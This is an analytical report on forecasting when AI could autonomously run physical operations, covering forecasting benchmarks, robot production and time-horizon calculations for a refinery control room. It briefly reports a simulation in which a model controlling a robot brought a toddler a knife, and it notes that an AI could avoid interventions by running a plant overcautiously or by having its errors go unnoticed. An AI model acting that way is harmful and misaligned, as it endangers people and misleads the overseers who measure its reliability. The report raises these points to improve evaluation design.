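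Another comparison supports the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concludes that leading models now roughly match superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment, which provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It considers the benchmark flawed and hasn't found models to be as good in its own work, though it admits that its sample is small. It also cites Metaculus professionals' wins "by a large margin", but this is no longer true of the two 2026 tournaments.

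Slow feedback does not by itself prevent AI from improving. The bots are no longer far behind, even though each question takes weeks or months to resolve. Developers can get around the delay by testing a bot on questions whose answers are already known, as long as they keep those answers out of its training data and search results. Models can also apply reasoning they learned elsewhere.

The improvement doesn't look much like the software trend. The bots made no clear progress against professionals over the first four tournaments, then nearly caught up within a year. Better language models may explain only part of the jump. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran many models with the same basic prompt. OpenAI's o3 scored 8.5, and GPT-5.2, which was released eight months later and is considerably better at programming, scored 8.6. Each score had a margin of error of more than three points. In earlier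 tournaments, at least one of these simple bots had reached the top ten, but none did this time. The winner ran several searches in parallel and combined repeated forecasts, so the engineering around the models probably mattered a lot.

Forecasts are also easier to learn from than field decisions. Metaculus defines in advance what will count as a yes, while two engineers may disagree about whether a repair was necessary. Past questions are plentiful and cover many kinds of public events, while serious plant emergencies are rare. Nearly everything a forecaster needs is available as text. As Good Judgment points out, tournament questions are short-term, so they are a poor guide to decisions whose effects take years to appear, such as how often to replace a pipeline.

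Most importantly, a forecaster doesn't act. A bot's forecast doesn't affect whether the event happens, so every forecast gets a score. But a crew leader who decides that a damaged power line is too dangerous to switch on never finds out whether it would have been safe. The tournament results apply best to predictions made in fieldwork, such as how many lines a storm will bring down. They are much weaker evidence that AI could decide which line to switch back on first.

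## What a forecast for physical operations would need

Forecasters have predicted dates for the automation of office work, the first robot that can build a house and the mass production of humanoids. Nobody appears to have published a forecast of when an AI could run a plant or dispatch trucks. Such a forecast would need a starting level of capability, a rate of improvement and a required reliability, and nobody has measured the starting level or the rate for these jobs.

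### Forecasts of office work and of robots

The best-known expert forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) leave out physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports estimates of when AGI will exist, made by a panel of AI experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does arrive, the median expert's median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. The superforecasters' median was 2047. The panel's definition requires an AI to beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of their labor. An AI could meet that definition before any robot could replace a pump seal. Control-room work is a borderline case, because operators do it at a screen but its results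 are physical.

The median expert on the same panel expected the best 80% time horizon on software tasks to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. AI had nearly reached that by May 8, before the survey closed, when METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 3.1 hours.

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives a median forecast of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated. Much of its argument is about which trend to extend. Extending the growth of Nvidia's revenue gives seven or eight years, while extending the fall in labor's share of the US economy gives a century or more. Forecasters of physical operations have even more trends to choose from, such as the number of robots sold or the miles self-driving vehicles travel between human takeovers, and their choice can affect the result more than the calculation does.

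Most robot forecasts predict when a capability will first be demonstrated or a product will launch. Nineteen forecasters expect the first commercially available robot that can build a personal computer alone in August 2030 (Metaculus, *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*). Sixteen expect general-purpose robots to build a small house in August 2032 (Metaculus, *Questions by exmateriae*), and 112 give a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot costing under $20,000 will be able to learn tasks from video before 2030 (Metaculus, *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning*). A robot could pass all of these tests and still be too unreliable to work unsupervised on a customer's computer.

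Experienced forecasters also disagree about the near future. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, one professional thinks several companies will almost inevitably sell competent general-purpose warehouse robots before 2030, while another calls humanoids experimental because they are expensive, slow and clumsy. Holson used to expect home robots to take at least 15 years, and now expects at least six.

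The track record of robot predictions is a reason to give forecasts wide margins of error. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) collects decades of predictions about household and general-purpose robots. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst said the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and in 2005 a South Korean minister promised a robot in every household by 2020. This past optimism shows how easily people mistake an impressive demonstration for a product, though it doesn't show that today's forecasts are wrong, since robots have improved a great deal.

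A forecast based on cost is much slower than one based on capability. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three-quarters of physical tasks in the US, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have, that share will reach 10% in 40 years. *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026) reports that prices have fallen by about 3% a year and that robots 20% cheaper would be competitive for only 0.8% of working time. For example, a robot with a camera can weld, but automating the surrounding work, such as moving large parts and climbing ladders, would cost about five times as much as a person.

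Anthropic also estimates that each year robots become able to do about 2% of the physical work they previously couldn't. Robots still can't do a quarter of physical tasks, so that is about half a percentage point of all physical tasks a year. This rate isn't comparable to the software trend, because a share of tasks can't exceed 100%, while the time horizon used to measure software progress has no upper limit.

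### How many robots factories could build

Robots have to be built before they can affect a warehouse, however capable they are. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate current robot production and ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 | Yearly output achievable by end of 2030 |
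|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | no estimate |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | no estimate |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million |

The last column gives the outputs that Denain and Rivière consider achievable without exceptional luck. They think 5 to 10 million humanoids a year is plausible if suppliers expand aggressively. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. The component in shortest supply is the precision reducer, a gearbox that lowers a motor's speed to give a joint the force it needs. Even if every existing supplier sold only to humanoid makers, current output would support about 500,000 humanoids a year. In past shocks, such as the Second World War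 and the war in Ukraine, yearly growth multipliers rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases.

The six-month doubling time for humanoids looks a lot like the software trend, but it starts from a tiny base, and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. Announced capacity is also a poor guide to output. The investor Palihapitiya (2026) reports in *Physical AI* that Elon Musk told investors in October that Tesla had begun early production on a line designed for a million humanoids a year. In April, Denain and Rivière thought the world's reducer supply could support half that number. For industrial robots, Robotics 24/7's *Deloitte* gives a consultancy's forecast of about 500,000 sales in 2026 and over a million by 2030, or roughly one doubling in four years.

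These limits apply to jobs where a machine has to replace someone's hands. An AI that chooses set-points can use the valves and controllers a refinery already has, and a dispatch system can send routes to existing trucks. For supervisory decisions like these, testing and approval are likely to matter much more than robot production.

### A procedure

A forecaster could build an estimate for one job in seven steps.

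1. Define the task and who acts. "Running a refinery" is too vague. "Keeping one distillation unit within its limits for eight hours, with a field operator to turn manual valves" is specific enough to test. The definition should state what the AI can see, what it may change and who can overrule it. *Mind2Act World* (2026), a robot benchmark, tests deciding, acting and the combination separately. A forecast needs the same separation, because decisions may improve faster than movements.

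2. Time competent people on the same task with the same information. They should be qualified operators, and the evaluators should record hands-on time separately from waiting. Averaging conventions matter a little. METR estimates that using an ordinary average instead of a geometric mean would lengthen its task times by about 25%. The operators' failures matter more, because they show how reliable people are.

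3. Set the required reliability from the cost of failure. If an AI saves $1,000 a shift and a failed shift costs $100,000, it breaks even at a 1% failure rate, assuming that the operators it replaces would not have failed. If they fail in 1% of shifts too, the AI can fail in 2% and still break even. Rare disasters need a separate and much stricter limit.

4. Test several generations of models on the same tasks, with the same tools and equipment. Written questions are not a good substitute. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that Claude models nearly always behaved safely in written scenarios, but Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations when it controlled a robot.

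5. Estimate the level and the rate separately. The newest model's horizon gives the level, and the slope across generations gives the rate. A forecaster who has only the level should report a range of rates instead of borrowing the software one.

6. Check the estimate at held-out sites, meaning plants or depots whose data played no part in it. Splitting records at random is not enough, because records from one plant share the same equipment, crew and habits. The forecaster should also hold out the newest model and try to predict its score from the older ones.

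7. Add the deployment delay last. Mixing it in earlier would make slow approval look like slow technical progress. The industry federation IFR notes that AI-driven autonomy makes testing and validation more complex, and that humanoids need certification under safety standards and clear rules on liability.

The work on real equipment that comes closest to the fourth step is a test of robot arms. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested nine general-purpose models on six tasks with one type of two-armed robot, including capping a pen and storing objects in a safe. They ran some models at several settings, with 20 trials per task at each setting. The best average score, with credit for partial progress, was 48.4%. Among the record-setting models released from July to October 2026, the score doubled every 53.9 days, with a 95% interval of 36.1 to 59.5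 days.

That doubling time can't go straight into a forecast. A score stops at 100%, so a model at 48% has only about one doubling left. The doublings are also unequal. By METR's formula with β at 0.6, going from 24% to 48% equals 1.8 doublings of the time horizon, while going from 48% to 96% would equal 5.4. (Both figures treat partial credit as a success rate, which is rough.)

The study's completion rates also depend on the action limit and the robot's reach, not just the models' skill. Models could take only 40 actions per attempt, and the weaker ones often ran out after wasting many on failed grasps. More actions would almost certainly have raised every model's completion rate. No model managed to stand up both bottles in the two-bottle task, where the arms had to stretch almost fully to reach them, and a better model may not overcome that limit. Leet and colleagues also report no human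 completion times, so their results can't be used to calculate a time horizon.

Still, the design is close to what plants need, and a modest number of models can give a useful estimate of the rate of progress. Suppose an evaluator tests five models released six months apart and measures each horizon to within a factor of two, with independent errors. The estimated rate then has a margin of error of about 0.63 doublings a year. If the true doubling time is 3.6 months, the 95% interval will typically run from about 3.0 to 4.4 months. If it is seven months, the interval will run from about 5 to 11 months, so the test can distinguish this moderate pace from the faster one. If it is 20 months, the interval will run from about 10 months to no improvement at all, so the test can barely distinguish slow progress from none.

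The evaluator can get these results without waiting two years if developers still offer the older models. Ilie and colleagues could compare a new model with human teams from the year before, which shows the value of keeping a test usable. But two models give only one interval, which can't show whether the rate is steady.

### A worked example

Suppose a refinery wants an AI to run a control room for an eight-hour shift with 99% reliability. Every input here is an assumption:

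- The shift is one eight-hour task.
- METR's logistic curve applies with β at 0.6, so the 50% horizon has to be about 200 times the length of the shift.
- The best current model has a 50% horizon of one hour in this control room, a little under half the horizon implied by the tasks OpenAI's researchers delegate.
- The horizon doubles steadily, every 3.6 months (recent software), seven months (software since 2019) or 20 months (METR's estimate for Tesla's driving).

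The required 50% horizon H and the number of doublings are then

H = 8 · 2^(4.595/0.6) ≈ 1,616 hours

doublings = log₂(1,616/1) ≈ 10.7

If each doubling takes 3.6 months, 10.7 doublings take about three years. If each takes seven months, they take about six years, and if each takes 20 months, about 18 years. Counting from the end of 2026, the AI would reach the required level in 2030, 2033 or 2044. The table changes one assumption at a time.

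| Change to the assumptions | 50% horizon needed (hours) | Doublings | Years at 3.6 months | Years at 7 months | Years at 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,600 | 10.7 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 17.8 |
| Logistic curve with β at 0.8 | 430 | 8.7 | 2.6 | 5.1 | 14.6 |
| Logistic curve with β at 0.5 | 4,700 | 12.2 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 20.3 |
| Constant hazard | 550 | 9.1 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 15.2 |
| Weibull curve | 32,000 | 15.0 | 4.5 | 8.7 | 25.0 |
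| 99.9% reliability | 23,000 | 14.5 | 4.4 | 8.5 | 24.2 |
| Start at 5 minutes | 1,600 | 14.2 | 4.3 | 8.3 | 23.7 |
| Start at 40 hours | 1,600 | 5.3 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 8.9 |

The doubling time matters most. Increasing it from 3.6 months to 20 makes every forecast wait 5.6 times as long, while replacing the logistic curve with the Weibull one adds only about 40%. A twofold error in the starting level shifts the date by one doubling time. A company with a limited budget would therefore do better to test several models roughly than to measure one precisely.

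All the rows depend on the reliability curve keeping its shape. If the flattening in OpenAI's October figures was real, the last column could apply to control rooms even if driving is a poor comparison.

A forecast would also need to include the deployment delay. At Yokkaichi, 31 months passed between the start of the joint project and formal adoption. Adding 31 months to the example gives almost six years at the fastest rate and just over 20 at the slowest. Part of the deployment delay could overlap with the wait for better models, because a plant can connect its sensors, write down its limits and build a simulator before any model is good enough to use them.

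### When a time horizon is the wrong measure

Nobody could build a 1,600-hour control-room task to check the example directly, because that is 40 working weeks and the shift changes every eight hours. Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence (2026), doubts that many tasks are intrinsically a year long even in software, because people can divide most big projects into pieces that take a few weeks. If that is right, an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. METR notes that its suite has no tasks with repeated human feedback, so it is unclear whether a three-year horizon would mean working alone for three years or working under a manager. In the example, 1,600 hours is only another way to express a 1% failure rate on an eight-hour shift.

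The required horizon also depends on how the forecaster divides the shift. If the forecaster treats it as sixty separate eight-minute corrections, all sixty have to succeed in 99% of shifts, so each needs a success rate of 99.98%. The logistic curve then gives a required horizon of about 3,100 hours instead of 1,600, though the AI is doing the same work. Under a constant hazard, the division makes no difference.

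For continuous operation, a better measure is the mean time between serious interventions, M, much as METR used for driving. Under a constant hazard, and with M in hours, the chance of getting through an eight-hour shift without one is

p = e^(−8/M)

For 99% of shifts to pass without an intervention, the mean time between interventions (M) has to be about 800 hours, or 33 days of round-the-clock operation. By the rule of three, a plant would need to run for about 2,400 hours, or 100 days, without an intervention to be 95% confident of reaching that level. The first autonomous run at Yokkaichi lasted 840 hours, which by the same rule supports an M of at least 280 hours, or at least 97% of shifts without an intervention. That job involved only two valves, however. A plant can track M from one model to the next and calculate its doubling time without deciding where one task ends and another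 begins.

The plant should record other measures alongside M, because an AI can avoid interventions by running the plant too cautiously, or because nobody notices its mistakes. These measures should include how much the plant produced, how long it spent outside its limits, how quickly the AI noticed each fault and how serious the interventions were. For repetitive work, keeping pace also matters. *LIBERO-Industry* (2026) sets the length of its robot tests from the rate at which parts arrive. With 20 parts arriving 12 seconds apart, the arrivals alone take 228 seconds, and the test adds time for one robot cycle and a final buffer.

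A forecast for physical operations would need tests in which simulated time passes while the AI thinks. In *Mind2Act World*, thinking uses no simulated time, so a model can take a minute over a decision that should be made within seconds. That is reasonable for testing whether a decision is correct, but in a plant, a rising temperature would keep rising while the model decided what to do.

### The data that would help most

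Much of the necessary data already exists, but its owners have reasons to keep it private.

Incident and near-miss logs would supply realistic test cases and show how often people fail. The companies that run plants, fleets and power networks hold these logs, and regulators usually receive only the more serious cases. Publishing a log could reveal how a process works, invite lawsuits and discourage staff from reporting their own mistakes. Researchers would also need to know how many hours of operation each log covers, so that they could calculate the rate of failures.

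Many refineries and power companies train operators on simulators that copy their own control rooms. Researchers could run an AI through the same exercises, compare its times and success rates with the trainees', and reset each emergency to run it again. The operating company and the simulator's supplier typically share control of these systems, which can contain detailed models of a proprietary process. Trainees' scores are personnel records, so a company would have to remove names and probably get the workforce's agreement. If the AI scored well, it would still need to be checked at a real plant, because results in a simulator may not carry over.

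Companies that sell or run automated machines have the best data on how often people have to intervene. They would need to publish the number of interventions along with the miles or operating hours over which they occurred, broken down by site, conditions and software version. Tesla and Waymo both keep data of this kind private, and a warehouse-robot company has the same commercial reason not to publish figures that rivals can quote. Customers could ask for these figures as a condition of purchase.

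The most useful new data would come from giving an AI the live readings and recording what it would do alongside what the human operator decides. The operator would never see the AI's advice, so it couldn't influence the decision or make the operator less vigilant.

Reviewers can then focus on the disagreements, without knowing which choice came from the AI. A control room that makes one decision every 15 minutes makes 96 a day. If the AI agrees with the operator on 95% of them, about five a day need review. Testing newer models on the same readings would show how fast they improve on real decisions without another year of waiting, provided the recorded outcomes haven't leaked into their training data.

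Like ordinary plant logs, silent running can't show what would have happened if the operator had chosen differently, so it tests individual decisions well but a whole shift poorly. The plant would own the records, perhaps jointly with the AI's supplier, and would have a reason not to publish or even create them, because if an accident happened after the AI had silently recommended the right action, the record could be used in court.

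### Early signs

Repeating the test after just one year would change the forecast substantially. Suppose the three doubling times in the example are equally likely at first, and an evaluator measures the time horizons of two models released a year apart, each to within a factor of two. If the newer model's horizon is 3.3 doublings longer, the probability of the fastest rate rises from one-third to about 92%. If it is only 0.6 doublings longer, the fastest rate becomes very unlikely, and the probability of the slowest rises to about 76%.

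Some signs would justify an earlier date even before anyone has a full series:

- Changing only the language model, at several plants, makes its silent recommendations clearly better.
- Setting up an AI controller at a new site takes three or four months instead of 17.
- The time between serious interventions doubles within months on the same equipment, without a rise in accidents.
- A general model does difficult manipulation work commercially without training for each site. Epoch AI notes that the tasks already in service are simpler ones where purpose-built systems work well.

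Other results should move the forecast to a later date. Newer models might score very well in the training simulator but make no better recommendations on live readings, which would suggest that they had learned how the simulator behaves rather than how the plant does. Success rates on long tasks could keep rising while routine corrections still failed once in a hundred attempts. Intervention rates could also fall at established sites but start from the old level at each new one, in which case most of the progress would come from local engineering.

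Record humanoid production or a spectacular robot video should change a control-room forecast very little. A failed product launch shouldn't change it much either, unless the company publishes how often the machine needed help and why.
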